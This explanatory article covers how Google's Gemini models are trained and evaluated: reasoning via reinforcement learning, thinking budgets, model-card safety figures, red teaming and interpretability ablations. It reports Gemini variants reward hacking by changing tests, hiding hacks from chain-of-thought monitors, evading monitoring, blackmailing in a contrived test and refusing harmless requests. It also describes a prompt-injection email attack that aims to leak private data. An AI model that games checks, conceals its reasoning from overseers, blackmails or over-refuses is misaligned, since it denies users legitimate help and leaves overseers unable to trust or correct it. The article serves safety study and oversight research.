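Google held the first three places in the general text ranking for 23–29 November 2026, as reproduced in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
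| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 |

The tenth model had 1501 points, so Carbon would beat it only about 54 times in 100. The top ten included no OpenAI model, although in September Artificial Analysis had given Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score on its index of test results.

Carbon's lead is less certain than its rank suggests. According to IT之家, it already had 4,273 votes two weeks earlier. Its total then fell slightly while Argon gained about 8,000 votes, so Carbon had apparently stopped appearing in battles. Tom's Hardware reported that Google first offered the model only to cyber defenders. If the votes date from before its public release, the score would be preliminary under the 2025 policy.

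Google also didn't lead in every kind of task. In the separate ranking for front-end programming, Anthropic's models held the first three places. Carbon was fourth, 53 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which would be expected to win about 58 of 100 votes between them.

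## Reinforcement learning for reasoning in Gemini

Google trains both Gemini and Gemma with reinforcement learning that uses programs to compare the model's answers with known solutions. These programs reject wrong answers that an LMArena visitor may vote for. In Gemini, this training teaches the model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Users could first try the result in December 2024, when Google released the experimental model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

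### Rewards from checkable answers

What Google calls a verifiable reward comes from checking a response, not from estimating what people would prefer. In mathematics, a program gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶. Powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3 and 1, and then the cycle repeats. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is the second digit in the cycle, 9. The model writes four responses:

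| Response | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The last digits repeat 7, 9, 3, 1, and 2026 = 4 × 506 + 2. | 9 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | 7² = 49, and 2026 is even, so the power ends in 9. | 9 | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | The last digits repeat 7, 9, 3, 1, and 2026 divided by 4 leaves 3. | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | None | 7 | 0 | −0.5 |

In a common form of reinforcement learning, an algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. *Gemini 2.5* mentions changes to Google's algorithm that made long training runs more stable, but doesn't name the algorithm.

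A rater who didn't do the arithmetic might prefer C to B, because C finds the cycle and looks more careful. The program correctly rejects C. But it rewards B as much as A, even though B's reasoning is wrong, since 7⁴ is 2,401, which is an even power of 7 that ends in 1. A rater who understood the problem would prefer A. The program can correct B's mistake only through other problems, such as one with the exponent 2028, where B's method would give 9 again but the right answer is 1.

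The problems also have to be suitably difficult. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem half the time will produce a mix of right and wrong answers in 88% of groups of four, compared with 4% for a model that solves it only 1% of the time.

For Gemini 2.5, Google spent more computation on reinforcement learning than before and added tasks that require several actions or the use of tools. It combined checkable rewards with "model-based generative rewards", in which a language model judges the response. This allows training on essays and other responses that can't be checked automatically, but the judge is as vulnerable to reward hacking as any other reward model.

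### Why writing first helps

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If Gemini had to answer the question about 7²⁰²⁶ with its first token, it would have to find the cycle, divide 2026 by 4 and choose the digit in one pass through the network. Writing out intermediate steps before answering lets it record "2026 = 4 × 506 + 2" and use the remainder in later passes. Google calls this stage "thinking", and according to *Gemini 2.5* it can take tens of thousands of passes.

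Flan-PaLM had learned to write chains of thought by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of reasoning. The model tries various approaches, and training strengthens whatever tends to come before a correct answer.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model useful habits that nobody rewarded directly, such as checking its work. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will get all ten right about 60% of the time. If it rereads each step and corrects half its errors, its success rate rises to about 78%. Checked solutions therefore earn more reward on average, so training makes them more common, even though they are longer.

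### Flash Thinking and thinking budgets

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did especially well in mathematics and coding, according to the *Gemini 2.5* report. Google then extended thinking in the 2.5 models to all subjects and to questions about images, audio and long documents. These models set the length of their thinking, but developers can limit it with a thinking budget, measured in tokens. 9to5Google reported that developers could choose any budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens in the April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

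The thinking budget lets developers balance accuracy against cost. Google later charged $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without thinking. At that price, 24,576 tokens of thinking cost about 6 cents, while a 400-token answer costs a tenth of a cent. The difference is trivial for one difficult problem but not for a service that answers millions of simple questions.

Google tested the effect by changing the budget and measuring accuracy on three benchmarks:

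- AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.
- GPQA diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in science.
- LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

Accuracy rose with the thinking budget on all three. This is better evidence that thinking improves accuracy than a comparison between successive models. In its summary of a 2025 talk by Rae on Gemini's thinking, AI Engineer notes that performance and computation both rose from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, but that the models also differed in other ways.

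Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* gives scores for two models with thinking off and on. Flash-Lite is the smaller and cheaper of the two. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many subjects.

| Percentage correct | Flash-Lite, off | Flash-Lite, on | Flash, off | Flash, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 49.8 | 63.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| GPQA diamond | 64.6 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 82.8 |
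| LiveCodeBench | 33.7 | 34.3 | 41.1 | 55.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 11.0 |

Both models did clearly better in mathematics with thinking, but in programming it raised Flash's score by 14 points and Flash-Lite's by less than one. The gains were small on the two tests that depend more on specialised knowledge. A model that has never learned a fact about chemistry may not be able to work it out, however long it thinks.

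Thinking also explains only part of the gain in Google's headline scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.7% on AIME 2025, and 2.5 Flash scored 42 points higher with thinking on and 32 points higher with it off. Google had also changed the pretraining, the distillation from larger models and the rest of the post-training. Reinforcement learning may have contributed to the 32-point gain too, since a model that has learned to reason can still write out some of its working in the answer itself.

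Gemini 3 and later models have named thinking levels. Google Cloud lists four for Gemini 3 Flash, from minimal to high, and says minimal is as close as possible to a thinking budget of zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro has every level except minimal and defaults to high.

### Deep Think and parallel thinking

A single chain of thought can go wrong early and use its remaining tokens on a bad idea. Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google gave to trusted testers in June 2025, also uses parallel thinking. It develops several hypotheses at once and critiques them before answering.

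Deep Think's approach resembles reranking. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time, five independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 92% of the time. The user benefits only if the system identifies a correct attempt, so the quality of the critique matters as much as the number of attempts. In its description, Google does not specify how many hypotheses Deep Think considers, whether one can draw on another, or how the system combines them.

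Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) also gives few details about the training. Google started with the same kinds of data it used for the other 2.5 models, including example responses and human preferences. It then applied "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that can use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. It also gave the model access to a selection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. Deep Think can write up to 192,000 tokens, three times as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

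Google published these scores for the version in the Gemini app, without tools:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.2% | 87.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 31.6% | 60.7% |

The better reasoning came with some drawbacks. Deep Think did 9.9% worse than 2.5 Pro at following instructions while remaining safe, and Google says it sometimes refused harmless requests, though it's unclear whether reinforcement learning caused this. Google also found that the model had enough technical knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards to reach an early-warning threshold. The company hadn't determined whether the model could give an attacker significant help, but added safeguards as a precaution.

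### The Olympiad and ARC-AGI-2

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual competition in which school students have to write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. A program can't grade an ordinary written proof by comparing its last line with an answer key, because the marks depend on the argument.

In July 2025 Google announced that an advanced version of Deep Think had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The version available to subscribers in the Gemini app scored 60.7%, or about 25 points, a bronze-medal result. Google had made this version faster because the gold-medal model could take hours on difficult problems.

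Deep Think's score is also hard to compare directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Deep Think's comes from single attempts, while the 31.6% for 2.5 Pro comes from MathArena, an outside site, and uses the best of 32 attempts. Using the best of 32 favours 2.5 Pro, which makes Deep Think's lead more impressive, but one Deep Think attempt already contains several lines of reasoning, and the comparison doesn't control for computation.

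ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning with visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In February 2026 Google reported that an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%, a result verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Such puzzles also suit reinforcement learning, because a program can check every square of the answer. Developers can generate similar puzzles in large numbers, so a high score may partly reflect practice with the format.

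### Argon's limit of one million tokens

Gemini 4 Argon can write up to one million tokens in a single response, compared with 64,000 for earlier models. *From coding to cyber defence* (Kumari, 2026) gives limits of 300,000 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT. The higher limit matters less for ordinary replies than for tasks such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program, where the model can refer to its earlier decisions without splitting the work into separate sessions.

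Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that the room to generate hundreds of thousands of tokens "adds a new level of depth in reasoning". The token limit allows more reasoning, but only a test of accuracy at different lengths could show how much the extra tokens help.

杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, reports that Gemini 4 Argon's exact output limit is 1,048,576 tokens, but that the input, the thinking and the answer all count toward it. If a developer supplies 300,000 tokens of code, about 750,000 remain for thinking and answering. At Argon's regular price of $20 per million output tokens, using all of them would cost about $15.

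### What the reasoning text can reveal

A chain of thought may also help developers detect bad behaviour. For example, Gemini might be asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. It could cheat by changing the tests, and it might write in its reasoning that this would be easier than fixing the fault. A monitor, usually another language model, could read this and alert the developers.

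The monitor is useful only if the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing. Researchers have often found chains of thought that leave out the real reason for an answer. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) accepts this finding but argues that it mostly concerns easy tasks, which a model can do without writing out its reasoning. For example, Gemini might know the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ immediately and write an explanation that played no part in finding it. On a hard task, the model needs to write down intermediate results to reach the answer, so the text must contain information about how it got there.

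The same should apply to harmful plans that require difficult reasoning. If a model can't work out how to deceive its developers without writing down the steps, a monitor has a chance to find them. Shah and Farquhar say their team at Google DeepMind confirmed this argument in experiments, published as *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The argument doesn't apply to bad behaviour that needs little thought, such as deleting a file.

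A model could in principle reason in a private code that people can't understand. Shah and Farquhar say that Gemini-like models usually write readable language because they learned from human text during pretraining. That tendency could weaken, because a reward for the final answer gives the model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable.

Future models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Shah and Farquhar's team proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which estimates how much step-by-step computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. A model with greater depth can do harder tasks without writing out its reasoning. The team used the idea to study DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a passage of text over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. If readable reasoning disappears, Google DeepMind expects to rely more on AI control,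 which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it had harmful aims.

### Why Google doesn't train against its monitors

If Gemini's reward is lowered whenever a monitor detects it planning to change the tests, the model might learn to stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat without mentioning it. Either change avoids the penalty.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which reinforcement learning applied optimization pressure to the reasoning text. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

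With figures like these, a monitor could badly mislead developers. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and that the total also rose by 26%. The number mentioned in the text would fall from 89 to 80 while the actual number rose to 126. Developers who counted only the mentions would think the problem was getting slightly better. In a comparable run that hid the thoughts from the training signal, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation that pressure on the text caused the decline. This was a single small experiment, though, and a production run might behave differently.

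Google's stated practice for Argon, as quoted by Mowshowitz, is to "avoid training directly against our monitors". It also avoids using their output as a training signal, but does use their alerts to find and repair faulty training tasks. For example, if Gemini passes a programming task by changing the tests, the developers can make the tests impossible to edit. This removes the model's reward for cheating without rewarding it for hiding its thoughts.

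Training that doesn't directly target the reasoning could still affect it. The same network produces the thoughts and the answers, so training it to give answers that look harmless might also make its thoughts look more harmless. Google's policy reduces this risk but can't remove it.

Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which could make it easier for it to leave out a plan. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the Argon report, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often evade monitoring when it has a reason to, although this lowers its performance on hard tasks.

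## Gemini 2.5 Flash and its lower safety scores

Gemini 2.5 Flash can think before it answers, and it does much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash in mathematics and programming. But it broke Google's content policies more often in the company's own tests. The press reported this in spring 2025, based on figures for the April preview. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) shows that the version released in June did even worse.

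| Automated test, change from Gemini 2.0 Flash | April preview | June release |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, text prompts | +4.1% | +8.7% |
| Policy violations, several languages | −0.49% | +1.55% |
| Policy violations, prompts with images | +9.6% | +12.9% |
| Objective tone when refusing | +10.1% | +12.7% |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1% | +33.5% |

In the first three rows, a plus sign means more violations. In the last two, it means an improvement.

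### What the percentages measure

For the text test, Gemini replies to a set of written prompts, and a program judges whether each reply violates a policy. The policies cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus. The violation rate is the share of replies that the program judges to be violations.

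Google doesn't publish this rate, only the difference between two models' rates, which it gives as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease". The +4.1% therefore means 4.1 percentage points, for example a rise from 10% to 14.1%. It is easy to misread as a relative increase. OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the model as producing "4.1% more unsafe text", which would be a rise from 10% to only about 10.4%.

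Even when the change is read correctly, how serious it is depends on the older model's rate, known as the base rate.

| Violations by the older model | Violations by the newer model | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 410% |
| 100 | 141 | 41% |
| 400 | 441 | 10% |

All three rows would appear in a model card as +4.1%, even though the first shows a fairly safe model becoming five times as likely to break the rules, and the last shows a model that already broke them very often getting slightly worse.

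Google's later *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives a hint about which row is realistic. It reports a violation rate on text prompts 10.4 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A rate can't fall below zero, so 2.5 Pro must have failed on at least 10.4% of the prompts. Although 2.5 Pro is a different model and the test had been revised, this makes a base rate of 1% for 2.0 Flash look unlikely. Google probably chose many of the prompts to provoke violations, in which case ordinary users would see far fewer.

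Google also doesn't publish the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. If the rate rose from 10% to 14.1% on 1,000 prompts, the margin would be about 3 points and the rise would probably be real. On 200 prompts, the margin would be more than 6 points, and chance could explain the whole change.

### Google's explanation

Google had trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions more faithfully because the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests. A model that answers more requests will also answer more that it should refuse. DeepMind had seen a similar conflict in Sparrow, which broke more rules when trained only on people's preferences.

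Google also reviewed the flagged replies by hand and reported that they were "overwhelmingly" either false positives, meaning acceptable replies that the program had flagged, or "not egregious". Most came from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, usually in creative work such as historical fiction.

False positives can create a difference between two models' scores, even when the same program judges both, if one model refuses more often. Suppose the older model answers 400 of 1,000 borderline prompts and the newer one answers 700, refusing the rest. Every answer is acceptable, but the program wrongly flags 10% of them and never flags a refusal. The older model then gets 40 violations and the newer one 70, so the violation rate rises from 4% to 7% even though neither model gave a harmful reply.

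But the published score would be the same if 10% of the answers were real violations. Google's review should have shown whether they were, but the company put false positives and mild violations into one category and gave no number for either. Its wording would be accurate whether nearly all the flagged replies were harmless or nearly all of them broke the policies in minor ways.

Google's better evidence comes from its "assurance evaluations". A separate group runs these tests and hides the prompts, so the developers can't train the model to pass them. On the content policies, including child safety, this group found 2.5 Flash about as safe as 2.0 Flash. Google published no figures for this result either.

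### Tests and criticism from outside Google

Outside tests support the claim that the model refuses less. All Global News' *Gemini AI Safety Concerns*, which retells a TechCrunch report, cites SpeechMap, a test of how chatbots handle controversial requests, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less likely to refuse than 2.0 Flash. TechCrunch's journalists also got 2.5 Flash to write an essay in favour of replacing human judges with AI. Such an essay breaks none of Google's six policies, though, so these results can't show whether the model also complies with requests that are more harmful.

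Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an AI policy group, told TechCrunch that Google had given too little detail about the violations for outsiders to know whether there was a problem. This criticism is fair. Half a dozen anonymised examples with the program's verdict on each would have let readers judge what Google means by "not egregious".

The question mattered more because Google was about to open Gemini to children under 13, with parental controls. In September 2025, Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* rated both the under-13 and teenage versions "High Risk". The organisation, which reviews media for families, found that both looked like the adult product with extra safety features. It assessed the whole app and its filters, so its rating doesn't confirm that 2.5 Flash was less safe than 2.0 Flash.

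A test that penalizes both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones would be more informative than a violation rate alone. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced one, the Safety Index, on which a model can't do well by refusing everything or by refusing nothing. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks to get around refusals.

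### Comparison with Gemini 1.5

In the technical report *Gemini 2.5*, Google instead compared the same models with Gemini 1.5. The table gives the changes from Gemini 1.5 Flash for the Flash models and from Gemini 1.5 Pro for 2.5 Pro.

| Measure | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Policy violations, other languages | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
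| Policy violations, prompts with images | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Helpfulness and following instructions | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

Against this baseline, 2.5 Flash appears to improve on English text, although it still does worse than 2.0 Flash. Violations on prompts with images rose for every model, including the small 2.0 Flash-Lite. The last row supports Google's account that the 2.0 models became less helpful as they became safer.

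The model card and *Gemini 2.5* differ on how much violations rose from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash. If the figures in *Gemini 2.5* are also percentage points, subtracting the 2.0 Flash column from the 2.5 Flash column gives increases of 4.5 points for English text, 8.9 for other languages and 1.2 for images. The model card gives 8.7, 1.55 and 12.9 for the same measures in the June release. *Gemini 2.5* warns that Google had recently updated its text tests, so its results aren't comparable with earlier ones. Both documents show 2.5 Flash doing worse than 2.0 Flash on all three measures, but whether the main problem was with images or other languages seems to depend on the version of the test.

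### Automated red teaming

A fixed set of prompts covers only the weaknesses its writers thought of. Google therefore also uses automated red teaming, in which language models search for new ones:

1. An attacker, which is a Gemini model with special instructions, receives a goal, such as getting the target to give dangerous instructions. Google bases these goals on its policies, current news topics and past incidents.
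2. The attacker writes to the target model in ordinary language. Like a real user, it has no access to the target's parameters.
3. Judges, which are also Gemini models, score the target's reply against the policy.
4. The attacker uses the score as a reward and tries to write a more effective message.

Sparrow's paid participants did much the same job by hand. Google's program finds thousands of useful examples an hour, and the developers turn them into new tests and training data. Attackers can also look for unhelpful replies, for instance by asking harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table gives the percentages of violations the attackers found.

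| Violation | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 38.3 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 43.5 | 24.3 |
| Unhelpful replies | 9.5 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 6.1 |

These are actual rates, so the base-rate problem does not apply. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced dangerous content 1.7 percentage points more often than 2.0 Flash, a relative increase of about 7%, and gave fewer unhelpful replies. That looks like a reasonable trade for the harms this table covers, but the table leaves out sexual and hateful content, which Google found made up most of the extra violations in its other tests. The attackers, judges and target are also all Gemini models, so a judge may miss the same harms as the model it is judging.

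Google tests the models' security by attacking them in a similar way. In one test, a program hides instructions in an email that the user asks Gemini to summarise. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the user's private data, here invented passport numbers, to the attacker. One method, which tries out creative scenarios such as role play, worked better on 2.0 Flash than on 1.5 Flash, which Google attributes to the newer model's greater abilities. After Google trained the 2.5 models on such attacks, they resisted all the methods better, though attacks still succeeded more often on 2.5 Pro than on 2.5 Flash.

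### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and within days offered the model to all users of the free app. Two of its earlier promises seemed to require a model card. Fortune (2025) pointed to Google's 2023 pledge at the White House to publish reports on all major models more powerful than the existing ones. In 2024 Google had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. These include assessing a model's risks before deployment and explaining how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in the testing.

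Tulsee Doshi, who led Gemini's product team, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the full launch. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. The full technical report came in June.

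On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind. TIME counted 60 UK parliamentarians among its signatories. The online version of PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and made three demands:

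- Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested the model, and say when they did so.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also received the model. It also said the institute had received the model only after its release.

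The defence that the model was experimental is weak, because a product open to hundreds of millions of people is not a limited trial. It is less clear whether Google broke the Seoul commitments, which call for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google said it had run its own tests in advance. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of the commitment to assess risks, but of explicitly violating the one on disclosure. The second charge is stronger, because reporters asked about the institute's role in April and Google didn't answer until August.

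Google wasn't unusual in this. OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool also came 22 days late, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the time of the letter. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, said the group had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London.

The delay affected 2.5 Flash too. Google didn't test that model separately for dangerous abilities such as hacking, because it was weaker than 2.5 Pro. Anyone checking this part of the Flash card had to rely on the Pro card.

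### The same measures in Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google released the Gemini 3 Pro card in the same month as the model. Later cards replace the instruction-following score with one for unjustified refusals, meaning refusals of borderline but acceptable requests. The figures below also come from Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

| Change in | 3 Pro from 2.5 Pro | 3 Flash from 2.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro from 3 Pro |
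|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts | −10.4% | −3.1% | +0.10% |
| Violations, several languages | +0.2% | +0.1% | +0.11% |
| Violations, prompts with images | +3.1% | −2.3% | −0.33% |
| Objective tone when refusing | +7.9% | +3.8% | +0.02% |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% | −10.4% | −0.08% |

Gemini 3 Pro seems to have changed in the opposite way to 2.5 Flash, with fewer violations on text prompts and more unjustified refusals. The description of the refusal test leaves some doubt about what a plus sign means, but Google labels the +3.7% "non-egregious", as it does increases in violations, which suggests that refusals rose. Gemini 3 Flash improved on both measures, so a developer doesn't always have to give up one for the other. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that the next Flash model had 3.9 points fewer violations on text prompts and 2.6 points fewer across languages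 than Gemini 3 Flash.

Google revises the tests between model cards and warns that the results aren't comparable, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its newest models break the policies more or less often than 2.0 Flash did. Violations on text prompts rose by 8.7 points from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash and then fell by 3.1 and 3.9 points. Adding these changes would leave 3.5 Flash 1.7 points worse than 2.0 Flash, but that total combines results from different versions of the tests.

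Google's summaries are also sometimes more favorable than its figures. It wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on safety and tone, although two of the three safety measures were very slightly worse and the tone score barely changed. Both model cards repeat that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, again without giving a count.

For Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a 14-page card and a separate 217-page safety report. Mowshowitz says the card's scores for safety, tone and refusals all improved. He objects that the longer report compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always scores better. His clearest example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

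## Where Gemini's safety behaviour comes from

Google's model cards compare finished models, so they can't show which stage of training made one Gemini model safer than another. In 2026 Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team tested the effect of training stages by leaving some out. Two Gemini models each behaved much the same with or without the training that follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

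### Gemini without reinforcement learning

The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned them on Google's usual mixture of example responses. It left out all later training, including reinforcement learning, and compared the results with the production models on four groups of tests:

- Alignment dilemmas, in which an AI has to make a decision and one choice is wrong. A second model judged the decision and whether the response showed awareness of being in a test.
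- Refusals, measured on harmless prompts that look harmful and on prompts that really are harmful.
- Reward hacking. The model had to optimise a program, and a script that it couldn't edit timed the result. The judge counted how often the model cheated.
- 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio. Judges searched the model's thoughts and answers for unwanted behaviour, though many of their alerts were probably false.

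The two versions' scores were "remarkably similar" on all of these, which the researchers hadn't expected. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT combined, and they plan to focus on SFT when they try to change it.

A model that has never had reinforcement learning cheats on the timing task about as often as the production model, even though reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes a check. Something earlier in training must therefore account for most of the cheating. The comparison can't show whether that is pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, since both models went through both stages. The averages can also be similar if reinforcement learning makes a model safer on some prompts and less safe on others.

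The team warns against applying the result to other companies' models and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. Sparrow supports this warning, since reinforcement learning did reduce its rule-breaking.

### Why deleting bad examples often fails

In its next update, Google DeepMind's team reported that deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted habit often does surprisingly little to prevent the habit. To find out why, the team studied three habits that Gemini has after SFT and that some other models lack.

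| Habit | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | The user repeatedly tells Gemini that it is wrong | Average intensity of emotion, from 0 to 10 |
| Date confusion | 800 prompts ask for a summary of a document dated 2026 | Share of responses that doubt it is really 2026 |
| Blackmail | A highly contrived scenario gives the model an opportunity for blackmail | Share of responses in which it blackmails |

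The researchers began with seven possible explanations for why a habit survives filtering:

- The filter misses very mild examples, and the model generalises from them.
- The student model picks up a habit from unrelated text by its teacher, the model that wrote the examples. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it happens when both models started from the same initial parameters.
- The model adopts the character of an assistant that would write such examples, along with that character's other habits. It may have met this character in pretraining, or it may infer it from the SFT data. The team counted these as two explanations.
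- The prompts are at fault. They may not cover the situation in the test, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Or certain prompts may teach it something odd, however good the responses are.
- Pretraining has fixed the habit, and no SFT data would remove it.

To narrow down the possible sources of Gemini's safety behaviour, the team took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, and trained a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each of four sets of responses to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one set, and the fourth was Olmo's original data. Because the prompts were the same in every set, any difference between the resulting models had to come from the responses.

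Flash kept its date confusion and its tendency to blackmail when it learned from Gemini's responses, but not when it learned from the other sets. This suggests that the responses are the main cause of both habits. It is also evidence against subliminal learning, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference. The three habits did not change together, as they should have if a single "Gemini character" explained them all.

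The team then mixed the two kinds of response. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's response or Olmo's mentioned a date. The table shows how date confusion changed when the team treated these prompts differently from the rest.

| Responses to the 734 prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
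| Removed, with their prompts | Gemini's | Present |

The last row shows the result of filtering. A developer who tried only filtering would conclude that the date examples had nothing to do with the habit, but the second row shows that replacing those examples removes it. The Flan Collection ablations also removed one ingredient at a time, so they could have missed causes of this kind.

Without those 734 prompts, Flash has hardly any examples of how to treat a date, so it draws on related behaviour in the remaining Gemini responses. Olmo's responses supply the missing examples. The researchers don't know whether the habit returns because the other responses contain mild traces of it or because it fits the character they suggest.

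The 540 prompts with role-play in a response mattered most for blackmail. The team thinks Gemini often blackmails because it tends to play along with a story, so a student model that learns to role-play also learns to blackmail. Many other subsets also had an effect, including refusals, which a filter for blackmail would be unlikely to flag. Using Gemini's responses for only 89 prompts where one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

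These experiments used Olmo's prompts, and Google's mixture might give different results. Olmo is also an imperfect example of a model without the blackmail habit, because it almost never noticed the opportunity and may not be capable enough.

The practical lesson is to replace bad examples instead of only deleting them, which requires a teacher model without the unwanted behaviour. The team suggests that developers could produce one with reinforcement learning and train later models on its responses. The SFT-only comparison may therefore miss some of reinforcement learning's influence, since a stage that changes little in Gemini 3 Flash may still have shaped the model that wrote Flash's examples.

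### Training on documents about a better Gemini

Developers can also generate new examples of the behaviour they want. Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 3 Flash, starting from a short list of positive traits. Language models turned the list into two kinds of training data:

1. Documents that describe Gemini as having the traits. The model learns them by predicting text, as in pretraining. This stage is called midtraining because it comes before SFT.
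2. Chats in which a user asks for difficult advice and the assistant displays a trait. The model that wrote the replies had an instruction to show the trait, and the researchers deleted this instruction from the training data. Flash therefore learned to behave this way without being told to.

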